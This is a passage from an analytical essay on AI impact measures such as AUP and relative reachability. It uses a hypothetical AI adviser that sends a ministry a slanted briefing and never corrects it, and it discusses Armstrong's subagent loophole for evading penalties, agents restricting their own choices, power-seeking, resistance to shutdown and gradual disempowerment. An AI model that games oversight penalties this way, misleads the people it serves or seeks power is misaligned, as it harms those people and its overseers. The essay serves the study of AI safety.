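Without rollouts, the formula calculates the penalty as if the adviser will send a correction, but the adviser never does. With long rollouts, it penalizes the adviser as if no correction will follow, but then gives the adviser no reason to send one.

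### When another decision-maker carries on

The stepwise baseline treats inaction as harmless by definition. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures, criticized this assumption in a series of essays in 2020. His argument concerns a subagent, a second agent that the first builds to act in its place.

The essay *Appendix* gives the first example, in which a robot in a long corridor earns a reward when a robot presses a blue button. Squares along the corridor give any robot that reaches them the power to teleport, which stands for becoming dangerously powerful. To keep the robot away from these squares, the designers give it one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting. Moving closer to a teleporter makes that goal easier to attain, and moving away makes it harder. If the penalty for these changes is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor,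 always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

The robot can instead build a second robot from parts lying nearby. Building it doesn't change the first robot's own shortest route to the red button, so the first robot incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, while the second robot walks to a teleporter, becomes powerful and presses the blue button. The first robot's penalty stays at zero because it is doing nothing, just as in the baseline. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that a subagent completely undermines every impact measure with this baseline.

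Krakovna replied in the comments that the argument as stated applies to a stepwise baseline without rollouts, which misses all delayed effects anyway. With rollouts, the measure compares a future in which the first robot builds the second and then does nothing with a future in which it does nothing throughout. The second robot acts in only one of these futures, so the first robot is penalized for any effect the second has on the auxiliary goals. The first robot avoids this penalty in the example only because the auxiliary goal requires the first robot itself to stand on the red button and the second robot never goes there. Designers could add a goal that a subagent is bound to affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent was created.

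Armstrong answered that the penalty for building a subagent must be larger than the penalty for other useful ways of doing the task, and that a subagent with fine control over the auxiliary goals might keep it small. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters, and that building a subagent in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an initial inaction baseline from that moment on. The swap can benefit the agent by removing penalties that stepwise rollouts impose. On a winding road, for example, they penalise every turn of the wheel that averts a crash. She called this a general problem with inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

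The dispute then moved to whether a subagent could get around the rollouts. *(In)action rollouts* proposes a subagent that protects the auxiliary values only if it sees the first agent behaving as in the simulation, and otherwise acts freely. The later *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* concedes that this fails when the simulated conduct is inaction, because the first agent really does nothing and the subagent cannot tell the simulation from reality. It still claims, more narrowly, that the subagent must avoid changing the auxiliary values but can gain powers that the first agent could not have gained without a penalty. Armstrong thinks this undermines AUP, which is supposed to limit power, much more than relative reachability, which is supposed to preserve options. He argues from drawn gridworlds and algebra, so the essays show that such a loophole can exist, but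 not that a trained agent would find it.

### How far a persuaded minister resembles a subagent

Armstrong's first example depends on a subagent that carries on when the agent stops, and a persuaded minister does the same. He cuts the budget and drafts the abolition bill while the adviser sits idle and its penalty is zero. The subagent's role doesn't even require a mind. Armstrong remarks that a boulder could fill it, provided the agent sets it rolling in the right direction.

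The adviser differs from Armstrong's robot where the evasion requires precision. The robot writes its subagent's program, including what the subagent would do in situations that never arise, so it can hold its own auxiliary values constant. The adviser can't program a minister, who may ignore the briefing or ask the statisticians for their side. The minister was also making decisions before the adviser arrived, and would have made most of his later ones without the adviser.

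In the comments on the illustrated essay, one reader objected that AUP does not distinguish humans from subagents, and asked who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. Another called responsibility a red herring in measuring impact. In the case of the statistics office, a good forecast makes it unnecessary to decide who is responsible. Only the rise from 2% to 12% counts against the adviser, because the minister's other decisions occur in both worlds.

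The comparison depends on how much control the agent keeps. Armstrong points out that his agent must give up some control over the subagent. If the second robot obeyed shouted orders, its powers would count as the first robot's own and AUP would penalise the gain. A minister who does whatever the adviser suggests is like the obedient robot, so winning his trust incurs a penalty even if the adviser never uses it. If the briefing convinces the minister for good and he stops listening to the adviser, he adds nothing to the adviser's power. But a correction would then be useless, so on day 0 AUP would count the likely loss of the office, reduced by whatever discount the designers apply.

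The measure therefore most easily misses the case where a minister could still change his mind but nobody asks him to. The adviser only has to send the briefing when the measure's time window is too short and then move on to other work, which requires no cunning.

### An agent that restricts its own choices

Armstrong also argues that these penalties make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning it has a reason to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot starts seven squares from a red button and earns its task reward at a blue button eight squares away. The red button again defines its only auxiliary goal. The direct route passes within three squares of the red button. AUP penalises the robot for coming closer and again for moving away, although its plan never includes pressing the red button.

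With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the red button, these penalties add up to about 0.50 before scaling. If the robot could first block itself from turning south for 31 turns, the red button would become much harder to reach, and the robot would incur a single penalty of about 0.45. It could then walk straight past with no further penalty. But with Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996, the same block would incur a penalty of about 0.10 and lower the total penalty by only 0.03, so the robot would not block itself.

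In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong traces the inconsistency to how the penalty calculates what the agent could attain by following its best policy, rather than to the more obvious candidate, a baseline that resets at every step. Taking actions away from the agent changes which policy is best, and so changes the penalty. If the penalty didn't depend on the agent's available actions, even a stepwise version would be an ordinary reward based on the previous and current states, and the agent would gain nothing by restricting its own actions. He adds that a designer can instead describe the same restriction as a change in the state of the world, which makes the agent formally consistent but leaves its behavior unchanged.

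Switching to the initial inaction baseline would not remove this incentive. An adviser penalised for gaining influence could arrange for the ministry to take its advice only on statistics. The minister's growing trust would then help the adviser with fewer of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty would be smaller, but its briefings on the statistics office would be as influential as before.

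## The view that predicting further ahead repairs the penalty

The penalty has so far missed the vote on day 1,000 because of settings that designers can change, such as the length of the window and the discount factor. A defender of the penalty can therefore reply that designers should make it predict further ahead.

### The case for a longer look-ahead

With a good model and no window, the stepwise baseline counts the whole harm at the moment of the act, as the cancelling sum showed. Krakovna and colleagues' comparison covers every future step without a cutoff, so designers who use it need only raise γ. With a daily γ of 0.9999, the vote keeps 90% of its weight, and the expected penalty for the briefing rises from 0.00036 to 0.018. Nobody has to know in advance that parliament will vote on day 1,000 or that statistics offices matter, so the measure remains as value-agnostic as before.

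Raising γ has a drawback, because the factor 1 − γ in their formula then spreads the weight over a longer future. Suppose parliament refounds the office ten years after abolishing it, and the designers discount reachability steeply enough for the gap to count as a loss. The earlier formula for a temporary loss, γᴰ − γᴱ, then gives the last column.

| Daily γ | Weight kept by permanent abolition | Weight kept by a ten-year closure |
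|---|---|---|
| 0.996 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.9996 | 67% | 51% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 28% |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 4% |

No value of γ gives the ten-year closure much more than half its weight. Designers could drop the factor and add up the days of loss, but the penalty would then have no fixed maximum, and they would have to choose β again for every horizon.

### An epoch of a hundred years

Alexander Turner's original version of AUP, from 2018, looked much further ahead than the nine-step planners in his later experiments. The agent plans within an epoch, a fixed stretch of time for which Turner gave 100 years as an example. The penalty for an action is the larger of two changes in attainable utility. The first is the difference between acting and doing nothing, measured immediately. The second is the same difference measured at the end of the epoch, assuming the agent does nothing more in either case.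 Penalties add up over the steps of a plan, and Turner limited the total to a few units, where one unit is the penalty for a very mild act, making one paperclip.

With one step per day, the epoch lasts 36,500 steps and includes the vote. But the long-term comparison covers only the end of the epoch. If parliament founds a new statistics office in year 40, both worlds have one in year 100, so the comparison doesn't count the roughly 37 years without trustworthy figures. The comparison on day 9 had the same weakness. The immediate comparison also misses those years, as it did on day 0.

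An agent may stop running before a long epoch ends, and it can then attain nothing in either world. Turner proved that an agent certain to be shut down before the epoch ends does nothing, because the long-term penalty drops to zero and a safety rule then blocks every action. He meant this as a warning that the long-term penalty had stopped working. Few ministries will run the same adviser for a century, and an adviser that is certain it will be shut down before a century-long epoch ends will never write a briefing.

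Another of Turner's safeguards would stop the adviser from correcting the briefing. To keep agents from gaming the impact penalty, he suggested adding a prohibitively large penalty to any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects on its own task. The adviser's task is to please the minister, and the correction would annoy the minister, so it would incur this extra penalty.

Turner also found that dividing the same behavior into finer steps could increase the penalty without limit. He later tentatively reported a reformulation that avoids this. He wrote at the time that he did not know how to make the method tractable while keeping its other properties.

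### Comparing with a world in which the adviser never acted

Krakovna's proposed repair returns to the initial inaction baseline. This helps greatly with slow harms because, by day 1,000, the designers can observe one of the two worlds instead of forecasting it. Parliament has voted, and they need to estimate only what it would have done without the briefing. A wrong prediction on day 0 that the minister would ignore the briefing no longer causes the penalty to miss the harm.

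If parliament abolishes the office, relative reachability on that day measures a loss of 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196, because the office would have survived with probability 0.98. If the office survives, there is no loss. The briefing makes abolition 12% likely, so the expected penalty is about 0.024. An adviser that sent nothing would still have an expected penalty of about 0.004, because parliament might abolish the office anyway. The difference is about 0.02, as before. The penalty for sending nothing is a flaw because it gives an agent that did nothing a reason to interfere with the vote.

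Under this baseline the penalty recurs every day for as long as the loss lasts. But it starts late, and the adviser discounts future reward. With a daily discount factor of 0.996, all the daily penalties from day 1,000 onward are together worth about 4.5 times a single day's penalty on day 0. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth about 0.004 times that penalty.

Krakovna wanted to return to this baseline because it rewards good offsetting, such as stopping at the red light. To prevent bad offsetting, she suggested rewarding every state in which the task remains done. In the example of the vase on the conveyor belt, the agent would receive a reward of 1 for each step on which the vase is intact and would lose that reward by breaking it. She reasoned that designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but they can reasonably be expected to describe what it should achieve.

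Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. First, a state in which the task is done may itself have bad side effects, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore those side effects. Second, many tasks have no clear finished state. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The first objection applies to the adviser. Its task is to please the minister, so under Krakovna's scheme it earns a reward for every day he stays pleased. With β at 10 and a discount factor of 0.996, a correction on day 1 would spare it penalties of about 0.9 units. But if the correction permanently annoys the minister, the adviser loses the equivalent of about 249 days' reward. It will therefore keep quiet if the daily reward is more than about 0.0036 units. In the vase world, the designers can reward the rescue without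 rewarding any damage, but here the achievement, convincing the minister that the statistics office is wasteful, is also what causes the damage.

Even an adviser that has an incentive to return to the baseline could do so without sending a correction. It could lobby members of parliament, delay the bill, or slant a second briefing the other way. All of these lower the chance of abolition, and the formula has no term that favours an honest correction. Suppose the briefing prompts an independent audit, which confirms that the office wastes money. Parliament may now have good reasons to abolish the office, but the baseline is still the world without the briefing or the audit. The adviser then has an incentive to block a decision that people reached properly.

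The penalty also stops when the agent's episode ends. If the ministry retires the adviser on day 365, there is no later reward to subtract a penalty from. Designers can run inaction rollouts from the final state, but they would again be forecasting the vote, which still requires a good model.

For tasks with rare rewards, Krakovna proposed a hybrid in which the inaction baseline restarts from the agent's current situation each time the agent earns a reward. This removes the incentive to undo what the agent has just achieved. She added that the hybrid would still need inaction rollouts at every restart and at the end. Suppose the minister thanks the adviser on day 1 and this counts as a reward. From then on, the baseline world contains a minister who has read the briefing, so the penalty includes the harm only if the rollout on day 1 extends to day 1,000. If the adviser earned a reward after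 every exchange, its baseline would restart each time, and the hybrid would hardly differ from the stepwise baseline.

### What the simulated adviser should do

Krakovna also described a version with a single penalty, which designers calculate at the start by simulating the agent's actual policy and comparing the result with that of inaction throughout. Her reason was that the initial inaction baseline depends on how much time has passed since the start, whereas standard learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant.

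The single penalty would also remove the problem of an agent that is penalized once and never repairs the harm. "Send the briefing and correct it the next day" would incur no penalty if the correction works, while "send the briefing and say nothing more" would incur 0.02. This works as long as training selects whole policies. An adviser that makes a new plan every morning has already incurred its penalty by day 1, and nothing then holds it to the planned correction. Krakovna noted that the method needs a complete model of the environment, while an inaction rollout needs only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

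Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's current policy only for the world in which the agent has just acted, and regard inaction as the natural choice for the baseline world. That combination fails in the example of the twenty slanted notes. If the adviser continues its policy in the first world and does nothing in the second, the first note incurs a penalty for all twenty notes, the second for the remaining nineteen, and so on, for a total of 0.21 instead of 0.02.

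Letting the adviser follow its policy in both worlds gives the right total if it never makes up for a skipped note. But if there is only one briefing, which the adviser would send tomorrow if not today, the two futures contain the same briefing a day apart. The penalty is then almost zero, just as it is when the agent could still disable its off switch one step later.

A third possibility is to replace inaction with a sensible default. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road as a default, but they warn that such defaults are hard to define independently of the task. For the adviser, the default would be a balanced briefing, and comparing the actual briefing with it would isolate the effect of the slant. But someone would have to decide which facts a balanced briefing contains, so the measure would no longer be value-agnostic.

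### What each part of the calculation costs

Simulating an idle agent's future takes comparatively little compute. The agent makes no choices, so there is nothing to search, and the number of simulated steps grows in proportion to the length of the window. A future of 1,000 days takes 1,000 steps, and an epoch of 100 years takes 36,500. A designer who has a simulator of the ministry probably has enough compute to do this.

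Most of the computation goes into working out what the agent could still attain from the states that the rollout reaches. Turner and colleagues point out that relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. Correction has about 19 states, which makes about 360 pairs. A model of a country with just thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and 10¹⁸ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest calculating it over a set of representative states.

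Turner and colleagues expect AUP to scale better because it needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal. Those values still become harder to learn as the horizon grows. In the world with the box, their model-free agent got worse as γ rose from 0.996 towards 1, because it needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. That result comes from one small gridworld. It is also weaker evidence against the repair than it seems, because rollouts can predict as far as the vote, and the auxiliary values from that point on can use a moderate γ.

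Comparing the worlds at every step multiplies the computation by the number of steps. With 30 auxiliary goals and 100 simulated futures for each of the two worlds, the designers need 6,000 attainable values to assess a single briefing if they compare the worlds on one day, and 6 million if they compare them on each of 1,000 days.

The amount of computation needed for one such value depends on the method. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) assumes a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state and a reward. The algorithm tries each of k actions C times from the current state, repeats this from every resulting state, and continues to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples and picking the best action at each state.

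The running time grows as (kC)ᴴ. It doesn't depend on the number of states in the world, which helps when planning in a world as large as a country, but it rises exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and three samples of each, far fewer than the method would normally use, nine steps produce a tree with about 10 million end points, and twenty steps produce about 4 × 10¹⁵. Kearns and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions.

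The exponential growth in computation comes from searching for the best action at every step, so it doesn't apply to the inaction rollout. It applies when designers ask what the adviser could achieve if it tried its best for the three years after the rollout ends. They could instead search only a restricted class of strategies. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, also by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, studies how much simulated experience it takes to choose a nearly best strategy from such a class when the agent cannot observe the whole state. It proves that a finite amount can be enough even in an infinitely large world. For the adviser, the class might contain "withdraw the briefing", "write to parliament" and a few hundred other strategies. The calculation would then understate what a resourceful adviser could do, and its quality would depend on which strategies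 the designers included.

Researchers are still working on the exponential growth in computation. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) proposes a planner in which different branches of the search share sampled states instead of each growing a separate tree. It is meant for problems with continuous states and actions, which often describe physical systems. Sharing samples could help with a ministry too, but only if someone can first write down the ministry's states and how they change.

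### How many simulated futures a penalty needs

A single simulated future ends with the office either abolished or intact, so it can't show a rise in probability from 2% to 12%. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities instead of two individual trajectories, because in a sensitive environment two trajectories will differ whatever the agent does. When they wrote, they knew of no impact measure that did this. Designers would have to estimate the probabilities by simulating many futures with the briefing and many without it.

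Standard statistics gives the number. Suppose the designers want a test that reports a difference in only 5% of cases when there is none (two-sided), and that detects a real difference 80% of the time. For probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of futures they need in each of the two worlds is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Chance of abolition without and with the act | Futures per world | Simulated days in total |
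|---|---|---|
| 2% and 12% (the briefing) | about 100 | 200,000 |
| 2% and 2.5% (the first slanted note) | about 13,800 | 28 million |
| 11.5% and 12% (the twentieth slanted note) | about 65,000 | 130 million |
| 2.0% and 2.1% | about 315,000 | 630 million |

The single large act is easy to detect. Spreading the same harm over twenty notes increases the computation needed to detect the harm from each note more than a hundredfold, and an adviser that writes every day would require that computation every day.

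An agent in training wouldn't need a significant result for each note if random errors averaged out over many episodes, but in these formulas noise raises the average penalty. This is because relative reachability sets negative differences to zero and AUP counts them as positive. For example, if a memo has no effect on the vote and the designers simulate 100 futures for each world, the office will still sometimes fall more often in the futures with the memo, by chance. Under relative reachability, this alone produces an average penalty of about 0.0015, more than the true penalty of 0.001 for a slanted note. Simulating too few futures would therefore teach the adviser to write less, but would hardly teach it to write more honestly.

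Shared random numbers help with both problems. The designers simulate the futures in pairs and use the same random draws for both members, so that the same official falls ill and the same election is close in each. The two futures then end differently only if the act caused the difference. If the act never prevents an abolition, telling 2.0% from 2.1% takes about 7,800 pairs instead of 315,000 futures per world. For the rise from 2% to 12%, the number needed falls only from about 100 futures per world to between 70 and 80 pairs. A memo with no effect gives two identical futures and so no false penalty.

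The saving depends on each random draw deciding the same event in both worlds. If the briefing changes whom the minister meets the next morning, the draws that decided the outcome of one meeting in the first world may decide the outcome of a different meeting in the second. After enough such changes, the paired futures are no more alike than unpaired ones. Running more simulations also reduces only random error, and doesn't correct errors in how the model represents the minister.

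### What a proof can cover

Nayebi uses proof to address the horizon, aiming for a provably corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent maximises five scores, weighted to put safety first: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and, last, its task.

In the low-impact score, Nayebi's one-step variant of AUP, "doing nothing" leaves the world exactly as it is. The score therefore compares the outcome with a frozen world, not with one in which officials carry on without the adviser. This hardly matters over a single exchange. But if designers stretched the step to 1,000 days to include the vote, the score would count everything that changed in the meantime, whether or not the adviser caused it. An auxiliary value for "the office exists" would fall by 12 percentage points after the briefing instead of 10, and by 2 points even if the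 adviser had sent nothing. The longer step would bring back the fault of the starting-state baseline.

For an agent that acts over T rounds, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The limit is proportional to the errors in the agent's learned scores and in its planning, and it contains a factor that grows with the horizon:

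1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

The proof also requires the safety scores to outweigh anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Adjusting the weights alone achieves this only for γ below one half, or below one third for the low-impact score in the most favourable case. For higher values, Nayebi relies on capping the size of rewards. With γ close to one third, an effect ten rounds away has less than 0.002% of the weight of an immediate one, and the factor above is about 29,500 after ten rounds. After twenty rounds it is about 1.7 billion, so the limit is informative only if the errors are minute.

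In the same work, Nayebi also proves that over an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can decide for every possible agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that violates corrigibility if the program eventually stops and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi applies this result to agents that an attacker may have modified in any way. The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular adviser, and it concerns corrigibility, not the size of an impact penalty.

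Nayebi states that a checker using random sampling can decide whether an agent is safe over a fixed number of steps, in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description of the agent and environment. This is compatible with the exponential computation that sparse sampling requires, because checking a given agent means following what it does, without searching for the best thing it could have done.

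In that result, "safe" means that the probability of a violation within the horizon is exactly zero, which is hard to establish by sampling alone. A thousand simulated runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%. Nayebi has in mind the horizons of current safety tests, which are a few thousand tokens long. A checker could in principle use a horizon of 1,000 days, but it looks for violations such as disabling the off switch or weakening people's control of the agent. An adviser that sends one slanted briefing, waits for approval whenever it should and shuts down on request could pass, regardless of what parliament does on day 1,000.

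## The view that limiting the AI's own power is enough

The repairs discussed so far require designers either to predict the vote or to wait until it has happened. In a series of essays finished in 2020, Turner defended AUP in a way that requires neither. He argued that the worst outcomes come from AI systems gaining power over people. A gain in power immediately changes what the agent could attain, perhaps years before the agent hurts anyone, so a penalty on that gain can work without anyone predicting the harm.

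### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's argument rests on what he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, that the best ways of pursuing an unaligned goal tend to cause a catastrophe because the agent has a reason to seek power. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal is unaligned if, for an agent that cares enough about the future, some of the best ways of pursuing it are not what people want. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. A meteor strike is a catastrophe for both people and trout, although they want different things.

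Two claims support the conjecture. First, people who still control their future can usually still make it a good one, so they have not suffered a catastrophe. Second, an agent normally has a reason to take that control away only if it needs the control for its own goal. The words "tend to" in the conjecture allow for exceptions, such as an agent that values harming people for its own sake, or one that mismanages a power grid and so triggers a nuclear war.

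If misaligned agents cause catastrophes to gain power, an agent that loses reward for gaining power has no such reason to cause one. With AUP, Turner tries to build such an agent by penalizing gains in its attainable utility over many goals, which is roughly what he means by power. In his example, an agent that makes paperclips should not build many factories or copy itself, but it can still make its existing production more efficient.

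Turner thought the conjecture was 70% likely to be true and that, if it is, an idealised version of AUP is 85% likely to prevent catastrophe. The probability of both is therefore about 60%. He thought it only 25% likely that a simple formula for preventing catastrophe exists.

Turner's mathematical work on why agents seek power supports the conjecture, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems, including those of Turner and his co-authors. Turner notes that his theorems cover only optimal behaviour in fully observable environments. He has since added a warning to the essays that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as an agent's goal, because rewards shape an agent during training and the trained agent need not pursue them. If misaligned agents seek power less often than he supposed, a penalty on power prevents fewer disasters,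 and other kinds of harm make up a larger share of those that remain.

### Two advisers

Suppose an AI adviser writes a weekly briefing for a ministry. Each briefing saves officials some work, and they gradually stop doing their own analysis. At the start, the adviser could settle 10% of the ministry's decisions any way it liked. Each briefing raises that share by one percentage point.

The adviser can now do better on almost any goal that depends on the ministry. After the first briefing it could settle 11% of decisions, compared with 10% if it had done nothing, so its attainable utility on such goals is a tenth higher. A nine-day window is long enough to include this increase. After 30 weeks the adviser could settle 40% of decisions. It has incurred a penalty every week, even if it has not yet misused its position.

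AUP's assumption that the agent will do its best for each auxiliary goal helps with the weekly briefings, because it means AUP counts influence that the adviser has never used. The same assumption made AUP miss the damage from the slanted briefing, because the adviser could have sent a correction, though it never did.

The adviser that sends a single slanted briefing gains no such influence. If the ministry ends its contract the next morning, then nine days later the adviser can attain no more than it could have anyway. The penalty is therefore zero, although the chance that the statistics office will be abolished has risen from 2% to 12%. Extending the window to the vote would help ordinary AUP, which also penalises losses, but not a penalty on power gains alone, because abolishing the office doesn't make the adviser more powerful.

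A reader raised a similar case with Turner, in which a health assistant has a badly specified goal that it achieves best when its user is dead. Killing the user wouldn't increase the assistant's power, and would probably lead someone to switch it off. Turner agreed that an agent under his penalty might still do bad things, but replied that this wasn't a catastrophe in his sense, which concerns existential threats. Abolishing one statistics office isn't an existential threat either, so even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't show that limiting power is enough to protect a particular institution.

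### Using the agent's own task to measure power

An impact measure that uses random auxiliary goals can fail to detect a gain in power. Turner gives the example of an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent could build a machine that intervenes whenever it pursues that goal and keeps its chance of survival at the original level. The agent could then become much better at its real task without being penalized.

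He therefore proposed using the task itself as the only auxiliary goal. An agent gains power in order to do its task better, so the designers penalise it for becoming more able to do so. The new penalty is

λ × (gain in future attainable task reward, compared with idling for one step) ÷ (loss of attainable task reward from idling for one step)

where λ is the weight and a negative gain counts as zero. The new divisor is meant to stop penalties from shrinking as the agent gains power, as they do under ordinary AUP. There, the weekly adviser's first briefing incurs a penalty of 0.10 before weighting, but its thirtieth incurs only about 0.026.

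Turner exempts the agent's immediate reward from the penalty so that the agent can do its task. This exemption covers everything the adviser earns from the single slanted briefing, which pleases the minister and leaves the adviser's future prospects unchanged.

Designers would choose λ as they choose β, by lowering it from a high value until the agent does something useful. Turner argues that this is safe if any catastrophic plan has a much larger penalty than a reasonable one, for example ten times as large. If a reasonable plan earns a reward r and has an unweighted penalty p, it becomes worthwhile once λ falls below r/p. At that value, a catastrophic plan's weighted penalty is at least 10r, so the agent rejects it unless its reward exceeds 10r. But no value of λ would stop the slanted briefing while allowing an honest one, because neither increases the adviser's power.

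In the Correction gridworld, the earlier model-free agent left its off switch alone only when λ exceeded 1, at which point it also had no reason to reach its goal. The new version left the switch alone whenever λ exceeded 0.125, and incurred no penalty for reaching the goal. This is a clear improvement, but it was shown only in one very small world. One critic objected that the new version cannot prevent ordinary side effects even in principle, because it ignores damage that doesn't affect the task. The critic also expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximise its task reward, depending on λ. Armstrong's objection that an agent can restrict its own later choices still applies to the new version, as Turner largely accepted.

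### The SafeLife test

The larger experiment mentioned earlier used the older kind of AUP, with an auxiliary goal unrelated to the task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports tests of it in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In Conway's game, each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Cells next to the agent stop changing, so it can disrupt a pattern just by walking up to it, and the disruption may spread.

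The agent's task was to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red cells. The researchers measured side effects by the damage to green cells, which the task reward ignored. At the end of each episode, they compared the green cells with how those cells would have looked without the agent.

The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train a neural network that compressed each view into a single number, and made that number the auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this goal it could attain. It then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps while the researchers raised the weight of the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared it with an agent that used the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. Some tasks used slightly different schedules.

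| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 27.8% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These results lend some support to Turner's view that a penalty doesn't need a long time horizon. The agent compared each action with a single idle step, and its discount factor of 0.97 halved the weight of an effect every 23 steps. In the task with more green cells, episodes lasted about 780 steps on average by the end of training, yet the penalty still reduced the damage visible at the end of the episode. This was possible because the damage started close to the agent, where it could affect the auxiliary goal at once.

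It is less clear that random goals work because they approximate general power. If they do, using more of them should measure power better, but four or eight worked worse than one. This surprised the researchers, who couldn't fully explain it. A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, also prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random yellow cells, although it earned less reward. When the researchers raised the weight of AUP's penalty well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

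The game also contains nobody who reacts to the agent as a person would. Turner and colleagues state that they neither assume nor model another agent. The yellow cells appear at random, and they don't model people who come to trust the agent or copy each other's decisions. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, mentions play with several agents only as a promising future use. The experiment therefore didn't test whether AUP detects people becoming dependent on an adviser, although Turner's defence depends on AUP doing so.

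### Effects that never reach the agent

Turner's caveat about effects far from the agent also applies to this defence. His example is a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet. If the agent has no use for the vase, the break doesn't change how much the agent can attain, however far ahead the designers calculate.

He replies that impact measures have two purposes, stopping agents from gaining dangerous power and preventing side effects more generally. He considers the first more important and thinks the second is hopeless without it, at least for an agent more capable than people. He also accepts that fully achieving the second would require more information about what people value. These priorities are reasonable for someone worried about a superhuman agent, but they do little to protect the statistics office, which a mediocre adviser could damage with one document.

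Another researcher objected that power becomes dangerous when agents with different goals interact, so a model must include at least two of them. Turner answered that a minimal design needs only to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself, without tracking anyone else's. But an adviser can change the balance of power between people. If the minister uses the slanted briefing to move official statistics into his own office, he gains power over parliament and the public, while the adviser gains none. Turner has confirmed that even his idealised version doesn't directly penalise an agent for giving its user more power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power (2025)* proposes measuring people's power instead.

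### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that impact measures address the most likely kind of failure. He expects AI to make the world change faster and become harder to understand. People would then have to rely on AI to get anything done, and would lose the ability to choose their own future. This could happen over a few months or years without any dramatic event. He asks in what sense this outcome has a higher objective impact than the behaviour people intended.

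AUP penalises at least some of the drift that Christiano describes, because the weekly adviser's attainable utility rises when a ministry stops doing its own analysis. But suppose a second adviser writes only balanced and accurate briefings. Officials come to rely on it just as much, and after 30 weeks it too could settle 40% of the ministry's decisions. Both advisers incur the same penalty, because AUP measures what they could do with their influence rather than how they use it. A penalty weight high enough to keep the ministry independent of the first adviser would also make the second much less useful.

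A defender could accept this and say that no ministry should depend so heavily on any adviser, however honest. That policy is defensible, but it limits the help people can get from AI. Christiano wants AI to help people negotiate, improve their institutions and manage the effects of other AI systems. He thinks low impact would matter most in a situation he considers unlikely, where people had the technology to transform the world quickly, had all decided not to use it, and were worried about doing so by accident.

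Christiano also differs from Turner on what AI systems should do about power. In a passage Turner quotes, Christiano writes that catastrophic scenarios arise mostly because AI systems fail to pursue effectively, on people's behalf, the subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources and influence. On that view, AI systems should acquire both for people, whereas Turner would penalise them for acquiring much of either. If some developers ignore the penalty, an AI subject to it may leave its users weaker than their competitors. Turner acknowledges that impact measures have downsides and that competition gives developers a reason to relax them.

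### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) later made a more detailed case, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and keep their cooperation. If AI does the work instead, those reasons weaken. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

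Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Losses of human influence in one area make losses in another more likely, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence policy and public opinion. Politicians might still pass the laws while asking AI systems what to pass, how to draft it and what the existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen even while each AI system does what its designers specified.

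Measuring each system's power separately can miss most of such a loss. Suppose 400 separate AI systems each come to settle 0.1% of a state's decisions. No single system can attain much, and each incurs only a small penalty. Together they settle 40% of the decisions, the same share that the weekly adviser could settle in its ministry. Turner's method for choosing λ doesn't help, because it works only when a catastrophic plan gains far more power than a reasonable one, and here the harm comes from the combined effect of systems that each follow a reasonable plan.

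From the start, Turner limited his conjecture to a single capable AI acting on the world and excluded risks from many people deploying similar agents. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, but it counts against the view that limiting each AI's power is enough.

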